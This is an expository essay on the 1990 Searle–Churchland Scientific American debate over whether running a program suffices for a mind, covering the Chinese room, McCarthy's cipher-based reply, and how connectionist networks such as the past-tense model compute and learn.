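# Connectionism and the 1990 Scientific American Exchange over Whether Brains Run Programs

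## The two articles and the question they disputed

The *Scientific American* exchange of January 1990 is a pair of articles about whether running a computer program could by itself give a machine a mind. John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the first article that it could not. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the second that Searle's reasoning fails. They also thought, for reasons other than Searle's, that the kind of artificial intelligence that researchers had pursued since the 1950s was unlikely to produce a thinking machine, and that machines built more like brains might.

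What made the subject topical was connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple linked units that learn by changing the strength of their links. Such networks do not look much like the step-by-step programs that Searle had attacked ten years earlier, and both articles take up the question of whether the difference matters. (Today's large language models are networks too, so the question now has a much bigger test case.)

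Peter Denning reported in *Is Thinking Computable?* (1990) that the editors arranged for each side to challenge the other's arguments. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle sets out his argument and then answers the Churchlands' analogy of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the Churchlands present that analogy and also answer Searle's thought experiment about a gymnasium full of people acting out a network. Each side clearly knew the other's case, although the page order makes Searle's article look like the opening statement and the Churchlands' like the reply.

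### Programs, Turing machines and the Turing test

A program, in the sense Searle attacks, is a set of rules for turning some symbols into others, identifying them only by their shape and arrangement. In the mathematician Alan Turing's early theory, for instance, a rule might be to write a 0, move one square left along the machine's tape and erase a 1. Such a rule does not specify what the 0 stands for, or whether the machine is metal or wood. A person can also run a program. In 1948 Turing described a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person with written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person could produce the moves without knowing that they were part of a game.

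According to the Churchlands, the hope that rules like these could add up to thinking came from Church's thesis and a result of Turing's. Church's thesis states that every effectively computable function is recursively computable. A function here is a pairing of inputs with outputs. It is effectively computable if some rote procedure will find the output for a given input in finite time. It is recursively computable if there is a finite set of operations that one can apply to the input, and then to each successive result, to reach the output in finite time. "Rote procedure" is informal, so nobody can formally prove the thesis, though the Churchlands say many lines of evidence support it. Turing then showed that a very simple symbol-manipulating machine, the universal Turing machine, can compute any recursively computable function.

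Together, these imply that an ordinary digital computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any input-output function that follows rules. If the way a person responds to the world is such a function, some program can reproduce it. Classical AI research, which tried to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules, aimed to find that function and write the program.

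This assumes that an algorithm can compute what the brain does, which the Churchlands qualify with "presumably". The physicist Roger Penrose had just denied it in *The Emperor's New Mind*, arguing that the brain may depend on quantum processes that no algorithm can compute. Denning, who discussed the book and the exchange in the same column, noticed that neither side of the *Scientific American* debate challenged the assumption. Even Searle supposes, for the sake of argument, that a program can talk as well as a person does.

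The Turing test measures whether a machine can talk as well as a person. Turing thought the question "Can a machine think?" was too imprecise to be worth asking, and in 1950 he replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which is which. According to Denning's summary, Turing guessed that by 2000 machines would be able to fool the interrogator for at least five minutes in 30% of games. The two articles describe the test slightly differently. The Churchlands keep to typed conversation and treat it as a test for "conscious intelligence". Searle has an expert compare the machine with a human who has a particular ability, which could be understanding Chinese or just doing addition.

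### Strong AI and the idea behind it

Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that running the right program is by itself enough for having a mind. He does not object to weak AI, the view that computer models are useful for studying minds, as they are for studying the weather.

Searle defines strong AI as the view that anything running the right program *must* be thinking, because there is nothing more to thinking than that. Someone who says only that a programmed computer might turn out to think, for all we know, does not hold strong AI, and Searle complains that the Churchlands treat the two views as the same.

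Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that first printed Searle's argument, writes in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that nobody was quite ready to admit to holding the position under the name "strong AI". He blames that label for much of the confusion that followed, and restates the view as computationalism, which many people did hold. Computationalism says that mental states are just implementations of the right program, and that the physical details of the implementation make no difference.

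They held it because of functionalism, the theory that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to doorstops, since anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is a brick or a shoe. If pain is like this, a creature from another planet could be in pain without having anything like our neurons. The general thesis, called substrate independence, is that having a mind depends on a system's organisation and not on its material. Strong AI adds that this organisation is a program. Since a program can run on any material that can implement it, Searle points out, a supporter of strong AI has to accept that a computer built from old beer cans, wire and windmills would have thoughts if it ran the right program.

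One can believe that silicon would do as well as neurons and still doubt that any program is sufficient for a mind. The Churchlands care a great deal about how a system is organised, including how its parts connect and whether they work in parallel, but rather little about its chemistry.

### From hamburgers to the Chinese room

Searle first published the argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), directing it at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. The paper gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people answer no, although the story does not say so, because they know how restaurants work. Schank's programs stored information about restaurants and could give the same answer. According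 to Searle, partisans of strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the story and that the program explained how human beings understand stories.

Searle tested the claims by imagining that he carried out the program himself. He is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the shapes in one batch with those in another. The people outside call the three batches a "script", a "story" and "questions", the rules "the program", and the symbols he hands back "answers". With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He has everything the program could give a computer, so he concludes that Schank's computer does not understand the stories either.

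Searle's 1990 version of the Chinese room leaves out the restaurant story. The man in the room now has baskets of symbols and a rule book good enough for open conversation, including naming a favourite colour. This requires a far more demanding program than anything Schank had, but Searle had said from the start that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's work and would apply to any Turing machine simulation of the mind.

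Harnad remembers being unimpressed when Searle's manuscript reached his journal, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, in 1979. He printed it with twenty-seven commentaries from other researchers (twenty-six, according to Searle's 1990 article), and it became the most influential paper of its kind that the journal had run. The computer scientist Pat Hayes defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of showing Searle's argument to be false.

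### Two questions, and what both sides accept

Searle begins his 1990 article by pulling apart two questions that people tend to ask in the same words. Can a machine think? Obviously yes, he says: a machine is a physical system that can perform certain functions, human beings are such systems, and human beings think. Could a machine think just by virtue of implementing a program? This is about programs and not about machines, and here he says no. (In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separates off a further question, the one in the title.)

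The Churchlands start with a narrower question. They ask whether a machine could think if it manipulated symbols according to rules that respond to the symbols' structure, which describes classical AI. A network that learns from examples might fall outside their question but within Searle's, which covers computation of any kind. This difference accounts for some of the places where Searle and the Churchlands talk past each other.

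The two sides agree on several points, though, including that a machine without living tissue might think. Searle calls the matter "up for grabs", and the Churchlands see no reason in principle why science could not build one.

Both sides also deny that the Chinese room understands Chinese. The Churchlands say outright that they agree with Searle on this point, but it is easy to miss because they also praise the critics who insist that the room as a whole does understand. They like those critics' refusal to grant Searle that symbol manipulation can never amount to meaning.

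Searle and the Churchlands both hold that a machine could pass the Turing test without having a mind, and that what happens inside it matters. Searle's reason is that the man in the Chinese room passes the test without understanding any Chinese. The Churchlands point to the record of classical machines, which were slow at recognising objects and bad at finding relevant knowledge in time, and to the better prospects of brainlike machines. This is a slightly odd reason to distrust the test, since a test of behaviour ought to catch poor performance.

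Readers misunderstood Searle on the first of these points almost at once. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Penrose's book in March 1990, attributed to Searle the view that a computer could not be conscious because it is made of transistors rather than neurons. Searle replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he held no such view. He wrote that aeroplanes fly without feathers but must share with birds the power to overcome gravity, and that a conscious machine could likewise use a different chemistry as long as it could do what brains do. Maynard Smith admitted the mistake and asked what consciousness depends on, if it depends neither on what the units are nor on how they are arranged.

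Searle holds that no program, on any machine and in any style of computing, is enough by itself to give a system thoughts that mean something. The Churchlands reply that nobody knows enough about meaning to rule out such a program, and that Searle assumes what he has to prove. They also expect classical AI to fail, but because it has the wrong architecture, and they think a brainlike network might succeed. Searle holds that computing in parallel makes no difference to his argument.

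### The first readers

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied within days in a letter to the magazine's editor. The Usenet group comp.ai, where people had been arguing about the Chinese room for years, already had a thread on the exchange, and Martin Taylor (1990) faulted both sides in a post there on 5 January. Taylor wrote that a brain goes on changing after it has produced a reply, so it may take the same remark quite differently the next time, while the man in the Chinese room finishes his answer and "just sits". This is a reasonable objection to the room as Searle describes it, but it applies less clearly to programs, which can keep running after they print something. Taylor in fact suspected that a program of that sort might be able to think.

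Denning finished his column on 31 January. He found both cases coherent and neither side persuaded by the other. His verdict is more reliable than his summary, which credits the Churchlands with arguing that a powerful enough computer could solve the equations governing a brain's neurons. Their article does not contain that argument. He ends by thanking Searle, the Churchlands and Penrose for strengthening our belief that we are more than mechanical devices. But Searle had said in his opening paragraph that human beings are machines, and the Churchlands had said that the brain is a kind of computer, so only Penrose could have supported that belief.

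Bourbaki's *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, a more careful account from inside the software industry, sorts the AI community's objections into cogent ones and silly ones, such as the charge that Searle is a bigot. One cogent objection is that the thought experiment may not make sense at its true size. If a machine needs about a million times the power of a fast workstation of the day to pass the Turing test, the man in the room would need a table some 500 miles on a side to hold his symbols. Applying one rule per second, he would take around 100,000 millennia to answer a single hard question. The arithmetic does not refute Searle, who regards speed as irrelevant because a slow thinker is still a thinker, but it makes it harder to trust one's sense of what such a system would understand.

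Bourbaki ultimately disagreed with Searle and believed that the essential properties of intelligence are purely formal. But he thought critics had reduced a serious philosophical case to the easily ridiculed picture of a man in a room, and that Searle had helped them by relying on it so heavily in *Scientific American*.

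## Searle's argument that programs do not suffice for minds

On its contents page, Scientific American (1990) gave Searle's answer in one sentence: "A program merely manipulates symbols, whereas a brain attaches meaning to them." The sentence compares brains with programs rather than with computers, as Searle intended. Searle defends this answer with a story about a man in a room and a short argument with three premises. The story is meant to persuade readers of the third premise, and most of the dispute is about whether it succeeds.

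### The man with the baskets

In the 1990 version, Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. Under a typical rule, he takes a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from the first basket and puts it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from the second. People outside who understand Chinese hand in small bunches of symbols, and he follows the rule book to hand other bunches back. When they ask for his favourite colour, he returns symbols that mean that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot, without knowing that the subject is colours.

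In Searle's Chinese room, the rule book is the program, the baskets of symbols are the database, and Searle is the computer. His answers pass the Turing test, but he says he could never come to understand Chinese this way because nothing in the room lets him learn what the symbols mean.

He then argues that if running the program is not enough to make him understand Chinese, it is not enough for any other digital computer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the reason he gave in a later version, that no computer, "qua computer, has anything the man does not have". The qualification "qua computer" is needed because a particular machine might have cameras or an unusual chemistry, though not by virtue of running the program. Searle also generalises from understanding Chinese to perception, thinking and the rest of cognition. He gives no separate argument for this step, though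 the reasoning does look much the same whatever the program is for.

### Three axioms and a conclusion

Searle then states the argument without the story:

- Axiom 1: computer programs are purely formal, or "syntactic".
- Axiom 2: human minds have contents, or "semantics".
- Axiom 3: syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
- Therefore (conclusion 1), programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

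Axiom 1 is the point that a program's rules take no account of what its symbols mean. Searle points out that this is also why computers are so useful, since one program can run on many kinds of hardware and one machine can run many programs. For axiom 2 he gives the example of thinking about the last presidential election. Certain words go through his mind, and they are about the election only because he attaches meanings to them. Axiom 3 is what he takes the Chinese room to have demonstrated. (He later adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, but conclusion 1 does not depend on it.)

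The conclusion follows from the axioms. If some program were sufficient for a mind, anything that ran it would have a mind and so, by axiom 2, thoughts with content. But by axiom 1, running a program consists only of formal operations on symbols. Some set of formal operations would then be sufficient for content, which contradicts axiom 3. The argument also shows that programs are not constitutive of minds, because if having a mind consisted in running a certain program, running that program would be sufficient for having one.

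So the argument is valid, but only if one reads two of the axioms as slightly stronger than they look. Axiom 2 mentions human minds and the conclusion is about all minds, so axiom 2 has to mean that nothing counts as a mind unless it has contents. (One of the objections that Searle lists is that nobody has semantics, and that brains contain only syntax too. Anyone who believes that will reject the argument here.)

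The other adjustment is more important. Axiom 3 could mean either that *some* formal operations come without any meaning or that *no* formal operations, however elaborate, guarantee meaning. Everyone accepts the first reading, since nobody thinks that a program that just prints "Ha ha" understands jokes. Only the second contradicts strong AI, which claims that the right program would produce understanding, not that every program would. Searle gets to the second reading by letting the rule book contain any program. Whichever program a believer in strong AI chooses, Searle argues that he could run it himself and still not understand Chinese.

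### What "formal", "semantics" and "sufficient" have to mean

In 1980, Searle explained "formal" by saying that he could identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer 2009) quotes the passage in full. In 1990, Searle went further and said that symbols have no essential physical properties at all, so a 0 could be an ink mark or a voltage. This later definition fits the theory of computation better than the earlier one, which suits a man looking at squiggles. Searle's argument works only if whatever a program guarantees is common to everything that runs it.

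Searle put this more exactly in 2010, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. The phrase "same implemented program" defines an equivalence class, meaning the set of all systems that run that program, whatever they are made of. To prove that the program is not sufficient for a mind, one needs only a single member of the class that does not have one. The man with the rule book is supposed to be that member. (The usual answer is that the whole room, and not the man, is the system that runs the program.)

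"Semantics" has to mean content that a system has in its own right. A railway timetable has meaning in the sense that people can read it, and so do programs, so axiom 3 would be uninteresting if Searle meant only that. But he also describes what is missing from the room as *knowledge* of what the symbols mean, which is slightly different. A dog that wants its dinner is in a state about the dinner, though it probably does not know the meaning of any symbols. Axiom 2 is about content like the dog's, while the story tests for knowledge of meaning. The two presumably go together in a Chinese conversation, so the difference may not matter much in the room itself, but it matters more when Searle extends the result to all thought.

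In 2010 Searle extended his claim again, writing that implementing a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia comments that the original argument does not directly support this, since someone could hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

The word "sufficient" is the most problematic. Shaffer breaks Searle's story into separate premises and identifies the weak point as the step from "the man does not understand Chinese" to "syntax is not sufficient for mental content". He imagines a world just like ours except perhaps for one law of nature, which makes meaning an emergent property, like liquidity, of any sufficiently rich system of syntax. In that world, a man with a simple rule book would not understand Chinese, but a man with a rich enough one would. Shaffer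 argues that nothing in Searle's story rules this out, and that the imagined world may even be ours.

Searle could accept most of this and keep conclusion 1. In Shaffer's world the program produces understanding only with the help of a law of nature, so it is not sufficient *by itself*. But conclusion 1 is then much less interesting and little threat to AI, because it would be true even if every computer that ran the right program did think. If "sufficient" instead means sufficient given the actual laws of nature, conclusion 1 is a serious problem for AI, but axiom 3 becomes a claim about what those laws are, which no definition can settle. Searle would presumably deny that a law like Shaffer's is possible, since he thinks that symbols as such have no physical powers for a law to describe.

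### What Searle says he has not proved

Searle's argument targets only strong AI as he defines it. He says that he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think, or that only biological systems can. He even thinks that some computers do think, because brains think and are computers in a trivial sense: one can describe anything that a computer can simulate as a computer, and computers can simulate brains at some levels.

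In his reply to the Churchlands, Searle also concedes that he sees no logically compelling reason why his computers, which give off heat and a humming noise, could not also give off consciousness. He considers the idea scientifically out of the question, but he does not intend the Chinese room argument to refute it. Such consciousness would not support strong AI, because it would come from the hardware and not from the program.

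These are large concessions, and the end of the article fits poorly with them. There Searle writes that a computer imitating thought has not just failed to reach the goal line but "doesn't even get started". Conclusion 1 implies only that running a program does not guarantee a mind, which leaves open whether a given computer has one.

### Whether axiom 3 begs the question

Churchland and Churchland allow that axiom 3 may be true but say Searle cannot claim to know it. Classical AI was a bet that the right pattern of formal operations, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same cognitive states people have. Assuming axiom 3 means assuming that this bet failed. The Churchlands add that axiom 3 already carries "90 percent of the weight" of conclusion 1, which is almost the same statement.

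The remark about weight does not show much by itself. The premises of any valid argument together contain its conclusion, and axioms 1 and 2 are so easy to accept that the argument was bound to depend mainly on axiom 3. The argument would be circular if nobody could have a reason to believe axiom 3 without already believing conclusion 1. But Searle does offer a reason, the Chinese room, and the Churchlands recognise that this is its purpose. They think it is a bad reason because it relies on what people find conceivable, which can mislead them. The 18th-century philosopher George Berkeley, for example, found it unintelligible that compression waves in the air could by themselves be sound.

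One would expect Searle to reply by defending the room. What he says is that he did not spend much time arguing for axiom 3 because he takes it to be a logical truth. This is odd, because when he introduced the axiom he said that the Chinese room had demonstrated it, and logical truths don't need thought experiments. (He did say there as well that it was true by definition "at one level".)

The definitions of syntax and semantics show that the two are different, but not that you can have the first without the second. Having three sides and having three angles are different properties of a polygon, yet every polygon with one has the other. In a 1992 book that Shaffer quotes, Searle calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor sufficient for it, treating the two claims as one. Shaffer objects that simply asserting the second claim assumes what the argument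 was meant to prove. He makes the same objection to critics who simply insist that the man or the room understands Chinese, since they assume that strong AI is true.

But Searle then argues for the second half. He asks the reader to suppose that undetectable Chinese thinking is going on in the room, and asks what makes it *Chinese*. One might answer that the programmers spoke Chinese and intended it that way. Searle then imagines that the man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a chess game, and that a woman looking through the window decides they are predictions about the stock market. "Which semantics is the system giving off now?" he asks. He thinks there is no limit to the number of such readings, so the symbols have no meaning of their own.

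Searle gives a non-circular argument that syntax does not fix meaning. If it did, a set of symbol manipulations could have only one meaning, but Searle says it can have any number.

One objection to the argument is that it assumes what an onlooker can read into the symbols shows something about what they mean to the system. Somebody who overheard two people talking in English could treat their words as chess moves, and the two people would still mean what they meant before. Searle would surely say that those two people know what they mean and that the man in the room doesn't. That may be right, but then the argument depends on the man's ignorance, and the chess example adds nothing to it.

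The other is the claim that there is no limit to the readings.

### McCarthy's letter

John McCarthy thought this claim was false and testable. He wrote a letter to Scientific American, dated 2 January 1990 in his files, but the magazine probably never printed it. McCarthy (1990) wrote on 3 April to Donald Michie of the Turing Institute in Glasgow that he suspected he would have heard by then if the magazine meant to print it.

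In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) complained that axiom 3 is vague because Searle does not make clear what he means by "semantics" or "sufficient for". He was still making fun of this in May, when he wrote in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990) that Searle's axioms lacked "a unique interpretation". But he thought the chess and stock-market example had committed Searle to the definite claim that a long Chinese conversation could just as well be a stock-market prediction in some other language.

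McCarthy asks the reader to take a Chinese sentence containing the character for "dog" and read it as a prediction about shares, with that character meaning IBM. The other characters then need new meanings for the sentence to make sense, and perhaps someone can find them. But when the character for "dog" appears again it must still mean IBM, and the first sentence has already fixed the meanings of some of the characters now around it. After a few more sentences, no consistent reading is left. A word that occurs only once can easily be given a different meaning, but that isn't enough to turn a whole conversation into a market forecast. McCarthy challenges readers to try it on one page of dialogue from a Chinese novel.

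People who solve ciphers know this effect well. The *unicity distance* of a cipher is roughly the length of text beyond which only one solution makes sense. McCarthy puts it at about 20 letters for a simple substitution cipher in English, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. He does not derive the figure, but a short calculation gives a similar one.

The key to such a cipher is a rearrangement of the alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ of these (26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1), and the base-2 logarithm of this number is about 88. So finding the key takes about 88 bits of information, the equivalent of 88 yes-or-no answers.

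The text itself supplies this information, because English is redundant. A letter picked at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits. A letter in ordinary English carries much less, because the letters around it make it easier to guess. The *u* after a *q*, for instance, adds almost no information. If we assume a letter in ordinary English carries 1.5 bits, each letter has 3.2 bits of redundancy, so only about one in 2^(3.2*n*) of all possible strings of *n* letters is sensible English.

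Now imagine trying every key on a cryptogram *n* letters long. The wrong keys turn it into more or less random strings, so the number of wrong keys that happen to give sensible English is about

2^88 ÷ 2^(3.2*n*) = 2^(88 − 3.2*n*).

The expected number of wrong keys that work falls to one when *n* is 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. It then drops very fast, to about one trillionth at 40 letters.

McCarthy assumed that English carries only about one bit per letter. The redundancy is then 3.7 bits per letter, and the answer is about 24 letters. A text this short also omits some letters of the alphabet, so the solver does not need the whole key, which brings the figure closer to his 20.

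For Chinese, McCarthy guessed that the distance would be longer but "surely not longer than a few hundred letters". That guess is too low if it refers to the whole key. With 3,000 characters in use, the key would be about 30,000 bits long, and since each character could supply at most about 11.5 bits of redundancy, it would take at least 2,600 characters to determine all of it. But someone reading a single conversation only has to work out the characters that occur in it, especially those that recur, and a few hundred characters of text might well be enough for that.

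The cipher calculation covers only readings in which each symbol keeps one meaning and the result is a text in an ordinary language. Searle did not require his man to follow those rules. McCarthy responds by using algorithmic complexity, which measures how long a description something requires. He concedes that there is a language in which the Chinese conversation is a stock-market prediction, but argues that describing this language would almost certainly take as long a text as the conversation, and that the description would have to grow as the conversation continued. Nobody could learn such a language. McCarthy adds that if texts and gestures had many equally good readings, children could not learn their first language.

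Searle is wrong if he means that all readings of a text are equally good, because the form of a long text restricts what it can sensibly mean far more than his example suggests. But he may need only the weaker claim that other readings exist, which McCarthy grants. If axiom 3 says only that form does not logically settle meaning, one absurdly complicated alternative is enough to support it. A defender of strong AI could reply that the right reading is the one with the shortest description. Since that is itself a formal property, form would settle meaning once we had such a rule for choosing between readings.

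Even then, a text could have only one sensible reading without the room understanding it. A 40-letter cryptogram has a unique solution, but the person who solves it already knows English and has some idea of what people write to each other about. The calculation showing that the solution is unique also relies on this knowledge to separate sensible strings from nonsense.

In drafts he began on Christmas Day 1989, McCarthy (1990) turns from the text of a Chinese conversation to the program that produces it. He imagines a scientist who can inspect the program's memory. The scientist matches some memory structures with Chinese characters and others with beliefs about the world and goals for the conversation, then finds that the program mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals. McCarthy claims that a substantially different set of beliefs and goals would almost never explain the behaviour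 equally well. He compares the chance of finding such a set to that of all the air in a room collecting at one end.

This answers Searle better than the cipher does, because Searle asked about the system, not the pieces of paper it produces. It is also much more speculative. McCarthy admits that no program of the time could hold a sensible general conversation, so nobody could try the experiment, and he does no calculation like the one for ciphers.

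McCarthy also stops short of saying that the system would understand. He writes that when there is essentially only one way to ascribe beliefs and goals to it, saying that it "really has" them is "optional," though he adds that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other. That may be true of other people, but Searle put himself in the room, and he does not infer from his own behaviour that he understands English and not Chinese.

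## How a connectionist network computes

Churchland and Churchland expected classical AI to fail because of how its programs had performed, and they credit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus with recognizing its weaknesses early. In a 1972 book, Dreyfus argued that existing programs lacked the vast unspoken background knowledge that every person has, and the common sense to use the relevant parts as circumstances change. Most AI researchers thought he was impatient with a young field, and that bigger machines and better programs would fix the problem.

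By the early 1980s progress in AI had slowed. Programs that simulated object recognition took far longer than a real visual system does, which was strange, since signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Programs also needed a lot of knowledge, and the more they had, the harder it became to find the few facts that mattered at a given moment. Searching through all the facts took too long, and rules of thumb for picking out the relevant ones worked badly.

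In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton begin by asking why people, who are neither quicker nor more precise than machines, are far better at perceiving natural scenes, understanding language and recalling what is relevant to a situation. The classic explanation was that machines lacked the right software, but connectionists thought that the brain computed differently.

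### Units, weights and layers

The units of a connectionist network loosely resemble neurons. Each connection between them has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland gives the example of a unit with three incoming connections weighted 1, 2 and 3. If the units at the other ends are all on, its total input is 6. If the middle weight were −2, the total would be 2. The simplest units turn on when their total input reaches a threshold, so with a threshold of 4 this unit would turn on in the first case and stay off in the second.

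Other units have an output that varies smoothly between 0 and 1. If *s*ⱼ is the output of unit *j* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, then the total input to unit *i* and its output are

*E*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ  and  *s*ᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*E*ᵢ)).

A total input of 0 gives an output of 0.5, an input of 3 gives about 0.95, and an input of −3 gives about 0.05. Adding a connection from an extra unit that is always on gives the unit a threshold.

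Many networks have their units arranged in layers. The input layer receives a pattern from outside, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are called "hidden". The outputs of all the units in a layer form a list of numbers called an activation vector. The network therefore turns an input vector into an output vector, and its weights determine which output each input produces.

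### A network worked by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs and should turn its output on when exactly one of them is on, a function logicians call "exclusive or". The network needs two hidden units, an OR unit and an AND unit, each connected to both inputs with weights of 1. The OR unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on if at least one input is on. The AND unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only if both inputs are on. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's activity from the OR unit's.

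| Inputs | Total input to each hidden unit | OR unit | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a hidden layer, a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires it to turn on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold must be above zero. Either input alone must turn it on, so each weight must be at least as large as the threshold. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

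*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the general limitation that networks without hidden units map similar inputs to similar outputs. In exclusive or, the least similar inputs, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), need the same output. The hidden layer recodes both (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same hidden vector, (1, 0), so the output unit can easily compute the answer.

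### Training

We chose those weights by hand, which is impractical for a network with thousands of them. Training instead uses examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are roughly correct. The Churchlands stress that this works even for a function that nobody knows how to specify, as long as there are examples of it.

Without hidden units, training is easy. If an output unit is off when it should be on, one raises the weights from the active inputs, and if it is on when it should be off, one lowers them. Hidden units are harder because the examples do not include correct values for them. Backpropagation solves this by working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the errors in the layer after it. If δₖ is the error signal for unit *k* in that later layer, the error signal for hidden unit *j* is

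δⱼ = (slope of unit *j*'s output curve) × Σₖ *w*ₖⱼδₖ.

A hidden unit gets a large error signal if it has strong connections to units that were badly wrong. Each weight then changes by a small amount, in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to and the activity of the unit it comes from. The smooth output curve matters because a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to a unit that is simply on or off, and so doesn't show whether the weight should be raised or lowered.

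### Representing things with patterns

A network could have one unit for each thing it needs to represent. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for something, and each unit takes part in several such patterns. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English aloud, represented speech sounds this way in its output layer. Here are six consonants and the five output units that distinguish them:

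| Sound | Voiced | Labial (lips) | Alveolar (gum ridge) | Stop | Nasal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A pattern across all five units represents *b*, and no single unit stands for it. Similar sounds have similar patterns, so *b* and *p* differ in one unit while *p* and *n* differ in all five. This helps a network generalise, because whatever it learns about *b* partly applies to *p*. The similarity also affects which mistakes the network makes. If the "voiced" unit fails, *b* turns into *p*, and NETtalk often confused the "th" sounds of "thesis" and "these", which differ only in voicing.

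A person can name what each of these five units means, because the researchers chose the meanings. Hidden units need not have such meanings, and Paul Smolensky later based a theory of thought on that difference.

### The past-tense model

Networks of this general kind date from the 1950s and early 1960s. They returned to prominence with the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), whose authors included several of the Churchlands' colleagues in San Diego. The most controversial chapter was Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. Linguists generally thought that speakers know a rule for forming the past tense, since children who learn an invented verb such as "rick" tend to say "ricked". Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that a network could produce such behaviour with no rule written into it. They compared this to a honeycomb, which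 gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on each other.

Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem, 460 output units for its past tense, and no hidden units. It represented a word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds, and each triple as a set of phonetic features. They first trained it for ten rounds on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then for 190 rounds on those verbs and 410 others, most of them regular.

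Children often say "came" correctly at first, then say "comed" for a while, and later return to "came". Similarly, for about twenty rounds after the new verbs were added, the network favoured forms like "comed" over the correct ones, then gradually recovered.

A toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows how one set of weights can handle both a rule and an exception. Each input pattern contains one of the units 1–3, one of 4–6 and one of 7–8. The rule is to copy the pattern but swap 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. One of the 18 patterns, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays as it is. After twenty rounds of training on just this exception and one regular pattern, each output unit was right nearly 90% of the time. Ten rounds on all 18 patterns then made the network apply the rule to the exception too, because training on the 17 regular patterns kept adjusting the weights to fit the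 rule. After 500 rounds, the network got both the rule and the exception right nearly every time.

Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the full model on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It produced over 90% of the sound features correctly and even came up with "wept" and "clung". But it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" as the past tense of "tour".

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince attacked the model at length in *On Language and Connectionism*. They counted failures on 24 of the 72 new regular verbs, including six, such as "jump" and "soak", for which the model gave no clear answer. People still quote the resulting success rate of 67% (48 of 72) as the model's accuracy. This count is harsh, because in 12 of the other 18 failures the model's strong responses included the correct form alongside a wrong one. Rumelhart and McClelland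 counted more generously and found that the model produced the right form for 60 of the 72. They added that young children did no better in a well-known experiment with invented verbs. Pinker and Prince replied that children improve as they grow up.

Other criticisms were more fundamental. The model's childlike stages depended on a sudden change in its training from ten verbs to 420, and Pinker and Prince argued that children's experience contains no such change. The model also could not distinguish some words, such as *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand, because they contain exactly the same triples of sounds. And it had no way to represent "any stem", so it could not represent a general rule for adding "-ed" to a verb whatever it sounds like. Pinker and Prince thought the model went wrong because rule-governed symbol manipulation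 was not its basic way of working. The Churchlands would soon list this as a feature of networks.

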